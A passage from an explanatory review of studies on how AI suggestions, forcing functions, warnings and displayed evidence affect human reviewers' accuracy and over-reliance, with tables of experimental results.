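Reminders probably don't explain the whole increase, though. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than either agreed with the unassisted workers, which suggests that the two models interpreted some labels differently from people. If so, workers who adopted the suggestions also adopted that interpretation. The change was large enough to affect a researcher's conclusions. Without suggestions, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the personal motives for a vaccine decision, with 4 quotes out of 200. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, it rose to 19 and tied for second most common.

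The workers had little reason to notice a problem. Those with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the community better, but they did no better or worse on test questions about the task. They also took longer, averaging 66 seconds per quote with highlighted labels and 78 with a plain list, compared with 54 for workers without suggestions. Part of the extra time may have gone on rating the suggestions, which the unassisted group didn't have to do.

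### How GPT-4's score rose without GPT-4 changing

Developers often use human labels as the answer key when they test a model. A common score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are in the answer key, and recall is the share of the answer key's labels that the model found. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so F1 is 1 for a perfect match and low if either precision or recall is low.

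Suppose a model gives a label to 20 quotes, and unassisted workers also give it to 20, but the two sets have only 8 quotes in common. Precision and recall are both 8/20, so F1 is 0.40. Now suppose other workers see the model's suggestions first, accept 16 of them, and add 4 quotes of their own. The model's labels are the same, but its F1 is now 0.80.

The real change was nearly as large. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted workers' labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers saw its own suggestions. The score for one GPT-4 label, about trust in community organisations, rose from 0.28 to 0.82. A developer who had only the assisted workers' labels would have concluded that both models were fairly good at the task.

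### Four policy experts

Schroeder and colleagues warn that online workers may be unusually easy to influence. An earlier and much smaller study, *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), suggests that expertise doesn't remove the effect. Four policy experts assigned topics to each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert worked on one transcript without AI help and on another where GPT-4's topics were already attached for them to check and correct. Choi and colleagues measured agreement with GPT-4 using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

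| Expert | Agreement, working alone | Agreement, with GPT-4's topics | Words per minute, working alone | Words per minute, with GPT-4's topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 68.9% | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 36.6% | 70.7% | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 59.6% | 62.2% | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 29.0% | 84.4% | not counted | not counted |
| Average | 43.9% | 71.5% | 96 | 225 |

All four of Choi and colleagues' experts agreed with GPT-4 more when they could see its topics, by between 3 and 55 points. The third expert worked almost four times as fast with hardly any change in agreement, so the speed gain didn't always come with more copying. Choi and colleagues left out the fourth expert's speed because of interruptions. Each expert read different transcripts in the two conditions, however, and four people are too few to estimate the size of either effect. The average precision and recall that Choi and colleagues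 report correspond to an F1 of about 0.50 against the experts working alone and 0.75 against the experts with suggestions, a rise close to that among Schroeder and colleagues' workers.

Unlike those workers, the experts were much faster with suggestions. Several differences between the tasks could explain this. The experts worked from transcripts of interviews about an hour long, where a first draft may save more searching than it does for a short quote, and they didn't have to rate each set of suggestions.

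In an earlier stage of the study, the experts had drawn up the list of topics themselves. Two of them started from GPT-4's list of 22 topics and mostly merged or removed entries, ending with 12. The two who started from nothing ended with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five topics that had no equivalent on GPT-4's list. One of these was "Policing and Surveillance", which the experts firmly defended although it took up a small part of the interviews. A filled-in answer gives reviewers something to check but doesn't prompt them to look for what is missing. The fieldworkers with their lists of homes had a similar difficulty.

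### How much does the format add?

These comparisons measure the information in GPT-4's labels together with the way the screen presented them, and only the presentation is a nudge.

In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, seeing suggestions in any format raised the majority overlap by 41 to 47 points. The three formats differed by at most 6 points, so telling workers that the suggestions came from AI can't have made much difference. The gap was wider for unanimous labels, where overlap was 38% with highlighting and 28% in the lowest-scoring format. This is the study's best evidence that highlighting has an effect beyond that of showing suggestions, but it isn't firm. The reported significance test compares highlighting with no suggestions, not with the lists. Each format had only about 50 workers, so a few compliant people in one group could account for much of a ten-point gap.

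A better test shows everyone the AI's answer and changes only whether the form is already filled in. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) includes such a test. Online workers read 40 short profiles and estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each person was to break the terms of release before trial or, in a separate experiment, to fail to repay a loan. One group saw an algorithm's estimate next to each profile. Another group saw the same estimate with the matching bubble on the answer form already filled in, but could change it.

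Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 minus the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, counting the outcome as 0 or 1. If a worker put the risk at 40% and the defendant broke the terms, the score was 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. In the pretrial experiment, workers without the algorithm averaged 0.750 and those who saw its estimate averaged 0.774. Also filling in the bubble for them did not significantly change the score in either the pretrial or the loan experiment.

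Scores only indirectly measure how often people kept the preselected answer. But the algorithm alone scored higher than the workers, and across conditions, groups that copied it more often tended to score better, so a large increase in copying would probably have raised scores. A small increase could have gone unnoticed, with about 200 workers in each pretrial group and 125 in each loan group.

This result is less surprising given how the task differed from the one in the organ-donation replication, which found an eleven-point default effect. In the replication, the preselected answer was the only hint about what to choose. Green and Chen's workers could already read the algorithm's estimate, so the filled bubble added no information and saved them only one click. They also had no way to look up the right answer, so accepting the filled-in one didn't let them skip any checking, as it would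 for many reviewers.

Few experiments are this well controlled. Most studies of pre-annotation compare a suggestion with a blank form, or change several features of the screen at once. No published experiment seems to have randomised only the order of the "accept" and "reject" buttons on an AI review screen, though every such tool has to put one first. Designers who want to know whether the order matters will have to test it on their own reviewers.

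### Why checkers keep a wrong value

Beck and colleagues, including Stephanie Eckman and Frauke Kreuter, who had both worked on the older survey research, connected that research to AI review. The survey researchers had given four reasons why checkers might keep an earlier answer: they want to save mental effort, they use a mental shortcut such as relying on a first impression, they like or trust the source, or they assume that the answer must follow some logic. In the experiment with emissions tables, Beck and colleagues tested predictions from the first three, and also tested whether a bonus would make people check more carefully.

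For half of the workers, the AI's first three values were all correct, and for the other half they were all wrong. This made no measurable difference to how often workers accepted or rejected the next seven values. Workers may have judged each table afresh, or they may have arrived with opinions about AI that three examples couldn't change.

The bonus had no clear effect either. It may have been too small or seemed out of reach. The pattern of mistakes suggests another explanation: a bonus can't help people find errors they don't know how to recognise. Workers caught 82% of the values with a spelling mistake or confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. They also spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong values and 55 seconds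 on right ones.

Workers' attitudes to AI did correlate with their performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half missed fewer errors and wrongly rejected more correct values, but were more accurate overall. The association between favourable attitudes and lower accuracy remained after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The workers who hadn't taken the survey, over half of the sample, performed about as well as the less sceptical half of those who had.

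Beck and colleagues call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but they couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways. The experiment also favoured sceptics, because four of the seven scored values were wrong. If sceptics rejected an extra five in every hundred wrong values and an extra five in every hundred right ones, they would be slightly more accurate than other people with that mix, but four percentage points less accurate in a queue where one output in ten was wrong. A manager who recruited sceptics because of this experiment might therefore see a bigger rise in correct outputs rejected than in errors caught.

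### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

The correction box had the clearest effect of anything Beck and colleagues varied. Workers who had to type the right value whenever they rejected the pre-filled one let more errors through but wrongly rejected fewer correct values.

In their abstract, Beck and colleagues write that requiring corrections "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept incorrect suggestions. This overstates their results. The abstract omits the fall in wrongful rejections, and in the results section they describe only a weak tendency to avoid work. Accuracy didn't fall. In the raw data, workers who had to enter corrections did slightly better, with about one extra correct verdict for every seven workers, but this difference disappeared in the adjusted analysis.

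Avoiding work could still produce this pattern. A worker who thinks a value is 55% likely to be wrong will probably reject it if both answers take one click, but may let it pass if rejecting also means finding and typing another number. Over many such cases, slightly more than half of the values let through will be errors, and the rest will be correct values that the worker would have rejected without the box.

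Part of the result may also have a more favourable explanation. A worker has to find the right value in the table before typing it, and sometimes it will match the AI's. The box may therefore have made some workers check more carefully before rejecting a value, while discouraging others from rejecting at all. Beck and colleagues' results can't separate these two effects, because they show how many values workers rejected but not why.

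Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also had no group that worked without pre-annotations. It shows what happens when rejecting pre-annotations takes more work, but not whether they made workers more or less accurate than an empty form would have.

Beck and colleagues suggest that teams could avoid the imbalance by splitting the job between two groups. The first would judge whether each value is correct, and the second would supply the right value for any that the first rejected. Reviewers in the first group would then do the same amount of work whether they accepted or rejected a value. However, a second person would have to read the table for every rejected value.

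Besides the extra typing, rejecting an AI output can have consequences that a reviewer wants to avoid. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who treats an algorithm's recommendation as the default action and faces a penalty for departing from it. A doctor may fear the consequences of ignoring a recommended procedure, or an official may want to avoid an audit. In the model, such people follow the recommendation more closely than the information in it justifies. Making the accept and reject buttons equally easy to press wouldn't help them, because the penalty comes from what might happen after they decide.

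Some tools make accepting easier still by letting people accept everything at once. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, point out that AI writing assistants often list many proposed changes and then show a single prompt to apply them all. Saying yes takes one click, whereas choosing among the changes means evaluating each one and acting on it. One group of students in their experiment faced this kind of prompt, but a configuration error stopped anyone who chose "accept some" from selecting more than one change, so the experiment gives no clean estimate of the effect of an "accept all" button.

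The rest of the experiment shows what happened when accepting and rejecting both took more work. Students on a data science course wrote a short proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. Tao and colleagues made sure that four of the eight were flawed. One, for example, recommended an invented or misapplied theory and cited fake references for it. The main comparison covered 129 students, who all decided on each suggestion separately. Some only had to accept or reject it, while others also had to write a reason either way.

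| | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 65% | 81% |
| Choice with a written reason | 41% | 86% |

Workers rejected less when rejecting meant extra typing in the correction box. When students had to write a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, they rejected far more of the flawed suggestions and no more of the sound ones. This may be because both answers took equal effort, but having to give a reason may also make people think, even though many of the students' reasons were superficial. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need another group of students who had to give reasons only when they rejected a suggestion.

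## Do pauses, forced steps and warnings make reviewers catch more AI errors?

Tao and colleagues required students to write a reason, which is a cognitive forcing function, an interface step meant to make people stop and think before accepting an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where such steps include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative before making a diagnosis. Designers of AI tools have since tried delays, hidden answers, reflective questions and warnings. Several of these made people accept fewer wrong AI answers, but often fewer right ones too, and overall accuracy rarely improved.

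### How each device should work

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three steps that hold back the AI's answer. In one, people answer first and then see what the AI suggests. This should keep the AI's answer from anchoring theirs, and they can look again where the two differ. Another makes people wait for the AI's answer, in the hope that they will form a guess in the meantime and check the AI's explanation against it. The last shows the answer only when people click a button, because people sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for and may read it more carefully when they have asked.

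A requirement to give a written reason applies later, after the reviewer has seen the AI's answer. The reviewer must then type something to accept the answer, which may make them think about it. A warning is much weaker, because it doesn't withhold the answer and the reviewer can ignore it without any extra work.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) gives a reason forced steps might work. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain from it, and if they have to think about the item anyway, they save less effort by copying the AI. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that the usual designs give reasons only for the AI's answer, so people who have been made to think still get no help with weighing the alternatives.

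### Carbohydrates on a plate

Buçinca and colleagues showed photographs of meals to 199 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and was right three times out of four. In the other cases, it failed to identify the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

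Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of its confidence. The rest had one of the three forcing functions, with a wait of 30 seconds in the delayed version. Each person tried two versions of the screen and answered twelve scored questions on each. These are the results for the choice of ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
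|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Buçinca and colleagues don't report the third row, but it follows approximately from the other figures and the AI's error rate. The forcing functions clearly made people less likely to copy a wrong suggestion, but they also seem to have made people slightly less likely to follow a right one, and the two changes almost cancelled out. In cases the AI got wrong, people with a forcing function still did much worse than people who had no AI. The forcing functions reversed a little under half of the drop in performance caused by the AI's bad advice.

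The effect was weaker for the whole decision, including the replacement. People copied the AI's wrong suggestion in full 30% of the time without a forcing function and 26% with one, which is not a reliable difference. Buçinca and colleagues also found no significant differences between the three forcing functions, so designers can't use their experiment to choose between a delay, a button and an answer-first screen.

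Buçinca and colleagues write in their abstract that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. Their evidence is mostly a correlation. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust the system less and be less keen to use it, possibly because they had noticed its mistakes. On average, participants found the forcing functions more complex than the ordinary AI screens, but their trust and willingness to use the system did not reliably differ between the two.

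The benefits may also depend on the reviewer. Buçinca and colleagues split participants into two halves by their need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Among those who enjoy it more, forcing functions cut the copying of wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. But both halves became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), which weakens the evidence that the benefits were unequal. The gap was clearer for the whole decision, where only those who enjoy effortful thinking more improved reliably. Buçinca and colleagues tested each half separately and did not report a test of whether one had gained more than the other.

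The half of participants who enjoy thinking more also liked the forcing functions less and trusted the AI less when using them, while the other half's ratings hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, which would also limit how much they annoy people.

### A disclaimer and an unstated answer

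Most studies test one kind of device against an ordinary screen. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, presented at the 2025 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three. They recruited 400 people through Prolific, another online marketplace. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. After each question, participants read advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and answered again. Good and bad advice were about equally common.

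One group saw the advice unchanged. A second group saw it with a disclaimer at the end, reminding them to verify the information because the AI might not have full information about their situation. A third group saw it with red or pink highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. The fourth group saw advice that left out the answer, so they had to work it out themselves. This advice gave either an argument for one option without naming it or every step of a calculation except the last.

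The table below combines these results with those of Buçinca and colleagues and of Tao and colleagues. Each cell gives the acceptance rate without the device, then with it.

| Device | Task | Wrong AI answers accepted | Right AI answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, waiting or asking to see the answer | Meals | 64% → 48% | 72% → 67% |
| Writing a reason | Suggestions on a student proposal | 65% → 41% | 81% → 86% |
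| Disclaimer | Logic questions | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% |
| Disclaimer | Jars | 61% → 53% | 80% → 74% |
| Implied answer | Logic questions | 56% → 37% | 66% → 58% |
| Implied answer | Jars | 61% → 45% | 80% → 45% |
| Highlighted uncertain words | Logic questions | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% |
| Highlighted uncertain words | Jars | 61% → 58% | 80% → 80% |

The figures from Bo and colleagues cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. For the jars, advice counts as right if it was closer to the truth than the person's first estimate, and as accepted if the person moved their estimate more than halfway towards it.

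Every device in the table reduced how often people accepted wrong answers, though not always reliably. To measure whether people got better at telling right advice from wrong, Bo and colleagues divided the acceptance rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice. The ratio is 1 if people accept both equally often, and higher if they accept right advice more often. On the logic questions, it was 1.17 for plain advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer, which was the only significant improvement for any device on either task.

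That result is weak evidence, because Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of this ratio, counting the jar estimates in three different ways, and a single result with p = 0.04 could easily occur by chance among that many. The disclaimer also did not reliably change the ratio for the jars, and none of the devices significantly changed final performance on either task.

The implied answer had the worst result. On the jar questions, people who had to finish the calculation themselves took good and bad advice equally often. Many probably kept their own estimate because it was easier, which is reasonable but doesn't depend on whether the advice was good. They also spent much longer on the advice than the other groups, while the disclaimer added hardly any time, so time spent on a screen is a poor measure of how well people are checking.

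All four groups had to answer before they saw any advice, which is itself a forcing function. Bo and colleagues therefore measured the effect of adding a disclaimer to that step. A disclaimer might have a larger or smaller effect on people who see the AI's answer straight away, as most reviewers do.

### Good outputs lost along the way

Whether a forced step is worthwhile depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the forcing functions in the meal experiment had the same effect on a review queue of 100 outputs, 10 of them wrong. Reviewers would accept one or two fewer wrong outputs and four or five fewer right ones. At these rates, the gains and losses would be equal if about a quarter of the outputs were wrong. That was the AI's error rate in the experiment, which explains why overall accuracy hardly changed.

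Only the written reason and the disclaimer on the logic questions were associated with people accepting right answers more often and wrong ones less often, which suggests that they improved people's ability to tell the two apart (discriminability). Highlighting on the jar questions didn't change how often people accepted right answers, but it barely reduced how often they accepted wrong ones.

A forced step also can't help reviewers who have no way to check the AI's answer. People looking at a photograph of a meal could see the bread that the AI had missed, but people looking at a jar of beans couldn't count the hidden ones, so extra thought was of little help. Similarly, Beck and colleagues' workers didn't know how to recognise some errors, and a ten-second pause would not have taught them the rules for a valid emissions figure.

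### Do general warnings work?

Disclaimers are easy to add and most chatbots already have one, but other evidence on their effects is less encouraging than the result on the logic questions. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people respond to plausible but false AI output, and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. In one experiment, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes were as likely to take its diagnostic advice as students who saw no notice. In another, a warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

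Warnings that describe where a system tends to fail look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which such descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. By Hansen's test, a note that a system often misreads dates would be mostly information rather than a nudge. Most reviewers learn nothing new from a general warning, and it gives them no reason to check one output more than another.

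Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it. Most of the experiments they reviewed measured only reliance, so if a warning has no effect, we usually can't tell whether people ignored it, checked and missed the error, or found the error and used the answer anyway. Each would require a different change to the screen.

### Questions about the AI's plan

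AI agents often present a plan before they start work, and a person must judge whether the whole approach makes sense. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on such plans with 214 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans had a planted flaw (a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft.

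Before giving their final assessment, one group only clicked "Proceed". Another had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A third chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. The last group did both exercises. Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the flaw.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. These two groups differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from the group that just clicked "Proceed". The groups also didn't differ reliably in how often they wrongly rejected the good plans. Ghosh and colleagues show these rates only as bars on a chart. They call the assumptions exercise the most effective at reducing over-reliance, which is true of the three versions they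 tested, but their basic comparison doesn't establish that it works better than no exercise.

An analysis in the paper's appendix adds to the uncertainty. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, it gives the assumptions group the lowest accuracy, 33% compared with 52% for the "Proceed" group, whereas the unadjusted results put the assumptions group highest. The appendix also reverses the order of the tasks, making the flawed plans look easier to judge than the good ones, so the analysis probably counted mistakes as successes. If so, the adjusted accuracy would be 67% for the assumptions group and 48% for the "Proceed" group. Even then, the appendix reports two tests of that difference, one highly significant and the other not significant.

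The assumptions exercise had two other possible advantages. Its multiple-choice options were written by GPT-4o for each step of the plan, whereas the what-if question came from a template, so participants may have benefited from the extra information as much as from having to think. The assumptions group also had only 45 people, compared with 60 in the "Proceed" group, although the researchers had assigned participants in rotation. More people had presumably dropped out of the assumptions group, and those who stayed may have been more patient.

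Participants didn't recognise which exercise worked best. They rated the combination of both most helpful, although it did not reliably reduce over-reliance. A team that asks its reviewers which forcing function to use could easily pick the wrong one.

Reflective questions did no better in a smaller experiment on meal planning for people with diabetes. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer 20 questions, first alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and finally with one of six aids. Neither reflective questions nor a request for the participant's own input produced a reliable gain in accuracy. With 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate gain.

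The earlier stages better show how far an answer-first screen protects people. In 203 cases where the AI was wrong, participants had already given the right answer, but they abandoned it 94 times after seeing the AI's suggestion. When the AI was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers, so they were about as willing to give up a right answer as a wrong one. Their overall accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, but copying the AI every time would have scored 78%. Chen and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so answering first may still have helped, but it didn't stop people from deferring to the AI once they saw its suggestion.

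### Hiding part of the explanation

Some designs give people the AI's answer but only part of its reasoning, so they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments on this. In one, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestions came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

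People were less likely to rely on wrong suggestions when they got a partial explanation than when they got none, and full explanations worked better still. This doesn't fit well with the idea that holding back part of an explanation makes people think. A full explanation of a path or a spelling correction may make a mistake easier to see. The main result covers only wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show whether partial explanations also made people reject more right ones.

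Showing more reasoning can backfire if people have to get through it before they see the answer. In *Explaining Too Much*, Fernandes et al. (2026) compared a plain answer with a screen that showed the AI's full reasoning and revealed the answer only after a click. They describe the second design as potentially "the wrong kind of friction", because it adds text and time and divides attention without helping people evaluate the answer.

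A gentler version of making people answer first is for the AI to respond to their reasoning. In *AI help me think but for myself*, participants making investment decisions explained their thinking, and the AI built on it instead of recommending an option. They made slightly better decisions than with ordinary recommendations. But the recommendations took less effort to use and gave people more new ideas, so the better choice depends on whether a reviewer is more likely to copy the AI or to miss something it could have pointed out.

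### Ten minutes of paid work

Most of these results come from online workers doing short tasks for small sums. Buçinca and colleagues paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes, and excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment typically finished in under ten minutes and earned an average bonus of seven cents. People with so little at stake may copy the AI more than professional reviewers do, so a forcing function could help them more. But they may also put less effort into the forced step.

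Short experiments can't show what happens once reviewers are used to a step. Someone who has to justify every decision may soon start pasting in the same sentence, and a reviewer who has seen a 30-second wait fifty times may use it to check their phone. Bo and colleagues expect people to learn to ignore disclaimers that are usually unnecessary, so they suggest showing them only when errors are particularly likely.

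The AI in these experiments was also wrong unusually often. Its error rate was a quarter in the meal experiment, about half in the experiments by Bo and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues, and three plans out of five in the one by Ghosh and colleagues. Participants who see frequent mistakes have good reason to become suspicious, and a forced step may help them notice the mistakes sooner. If only one output in fifty were wrong, the same step would mostly interrupt people who were about to decide correctly.

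Researchers have mostly tested interventions they designed themselves, and their abstracts tend to lead with the most favourable measure. Buçinca and colleagues emphasise the fall in over-reliance, which was clear in the first half of each decision but not in the decision as a whole. None of these experiments repeats another with the same task and screen. Only Bo and colleagues compared several existing interventions, and their results were among the least favourable.

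The delays also differ from those a review tool would probably use. In the meal experiment, people waited before they saw the AI's suggestion, so they had a chance to form their own view. If a tool shows the output at once and disables the "Approve" button for a few seconds, reviewers already know the AI's answer when the wait begins. The wait might still give them time to notice an error, but none of these experiments tested that.

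## Do highlights, confidence scores and displayed evidence help reviewers or decide for them?

Highlights, confidence scores and displayed evidence give reviewers information about an output, whereas pauses and reflective questions only give them time to check it. A highlight marks a passage that may need checking. A confidence score gives the AI's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct, which may help a reviewer decide how much checking to do. Evidence, such as a quotation from a source, lets the reviewer judge the output without relying on the AI's verdict.

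Any of these can also lead reviewers to check less. Reviewers may take a highlight to mean that the rest of the text is fine, or a high score to mean that there is nothing to find. A quotation can look like proof even when it doesn't support the claim. Review tools often show all three together, so researchers have tried showing people some parts of an AI assistant's work without the others.

### The AI's evidence without its verdict

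Jain and colleagues split online workers into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group fact-checked Gemini's sentences unaided, and each of the other nine saw a different selection from the AI assistant's work. The main comparison covers 280 sentences that the assistant was unsure about. Jain and colleagues ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. For these 280 sentences, that share was 62% or lower. The assistant's verdict was right on only 60.5% of them, so a rater who copied it would have done worse than the unaided raters, who averaged 69.3%.

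The table shows how seven of the displays affected raters' accuracy, compared with working unaided. It splits the sentences by whether the assistant's verdict was right, even for raters who never saw that verdict.

| What raters saw | Assistant's verdict was right | Assistant's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better (79.3%, unaided 71.3%) | No reliable change (64.0%, unaided 61.5%) |
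| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Verdict alone | Better | No reliable change |
| Opposing arguments for both verdicts | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Only the search results with quoted evidence reliably raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. The size of the gain is a little unclear because the unaided figures in the table average about 67%, while Jain and colleagues report 69.3% elsewhere.

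Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped most when the verdict was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If overall accuracy stayed near the unaided level, raters who saw the reasoning and verdict must have judged only about 40% of the sentences correctly when the assistant was wrong, compared with over 60% for people working alone.

Raters who saw the confidence score still relied too much on the assistant's verdict, even though every sentence in this comparison had a score of 62% or lower, a clear sign that the verdict was unreliable. The score may not have made this overreliance worse, since raters who saw only the verdict also did worse on the assistant's mistakes, though not by a statistically significant amount.

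A display can avoid causing over-reliance simply because people ignore it. Raters who saw only search results, or arguments for both verdicts, did no better or worse than unaided raters, whether the assistant was right or wrong. The arguments were twice as long as the next longest display, and many raters may not have read them.

Quoted evidence was the only display that reliably helped raters when the assistant was right and didn't lower their average accuracy at all when it was wrong. This doesn't show that raters recognised bad evidence, because the quotations may often have been sound even when the verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the assistant's final verdict was right, and an assistant can find a good source and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

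As raters gained practice, evidence also stopped reliably helping them on the hard sentences, and the full display with a verdict and confidence score reduced accuracy below the unaided level. These results come from a later round with the same pool of workers, in which unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%.

### Do people open the evidence?

Evidence only helps reviewers who look at it, and in earlier studies of AI answers with links to outside sources, people followed the links only 10–28% of the time. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) let participants click to open two short documents in the same window as the AI's verdict. Of their 208 online participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

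Each participant saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites and, for each one, chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict and a certainty score, another also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

| | Opened every document | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
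|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 83% | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 76% | 39% |
| Explanation of the AI's certainty | 55% | 71% | 32% |

Explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence but did not reliably change how often they used the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations needn't cause over-reliance when evidence is available. Some participants compared the explanations with the evidence and noticed errors in the AI's logic.

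However, all three groups had the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show what difference the evidence made. The task also pushed people towards examining the AI's work. In the first trial sessions, participants had to decide whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues then changed the question and added a five-minute limit per claim.

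Displayed evidence can also persuade reviewers for poor reasons. Warren and colleagues removed source names from documents and asked participants to treat them all as reasonably reliable. Participants still tried to guess the sources, and some gave more credit to documents that contained statistics. A review tool that shows a quotation without its source could lead reviewers to do the same.

### Finding a line in a court file

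The default judgments in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) are rulings a court can make for one side when the other doesn't respond to the lawsuit. "Default" here doesn't mean a preselected option. Many of these cases come from companies that buy unpaid debts and sue the people who owe them. Court staff in Los Angeles have an average of about four minutes to check that such a case meets more than a dozen legal requirements.

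Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that marks each requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and gives an explanation with links to quotes and tables in the case file, which averages about 55 pages. They trained 66 law students to review these cases and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes per case.

With the assistant, accuracy on the average requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by about 26%. Some requirements improved much more than others:

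| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports the last payment date, and the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Evidence supports the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Evidence supports the debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| The amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

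The first three requirements involve searching many pages for a particular fact, and a link to the right line saves most of that work. For the last one, the student mainly has to compare two documents, and the assistant made little difference.

Students with the assistant accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. But they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. Much of the improvement came from rejecting fewer valid filings. For the payment date, the share of rejections that were justified rose from 41% to 57%. The share of real defects that students caught also rose, from 91% to 97%, but with only 32 defects, that is a difference of about two cases.

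The experiment doesn't show that the citations prevented over-reliance, because no group saw the recommendations without them. The assistant was also more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements that Worledge and colleagues studied, so students who copied it would have improved almost as much as the students in the experiment did. The website also by default marked any requirement still unanswered after ten minutes as satisfied, which probably affected the unaided students more because they were slower.

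Jain and colleagues' raters did not benefit overall from a similar display of evidence, reasoning and verdict. Two differences probably matter. The court assistant was right at least 87% of the time on every requirement, while the fact-checking assistant was right 60.5% of the time on its difficult sentences. Court reviewers could also settle many questions by reading one line of the file, whereas a quotation from a website may be unreliable or irrelevant.

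### How people use a confidence score

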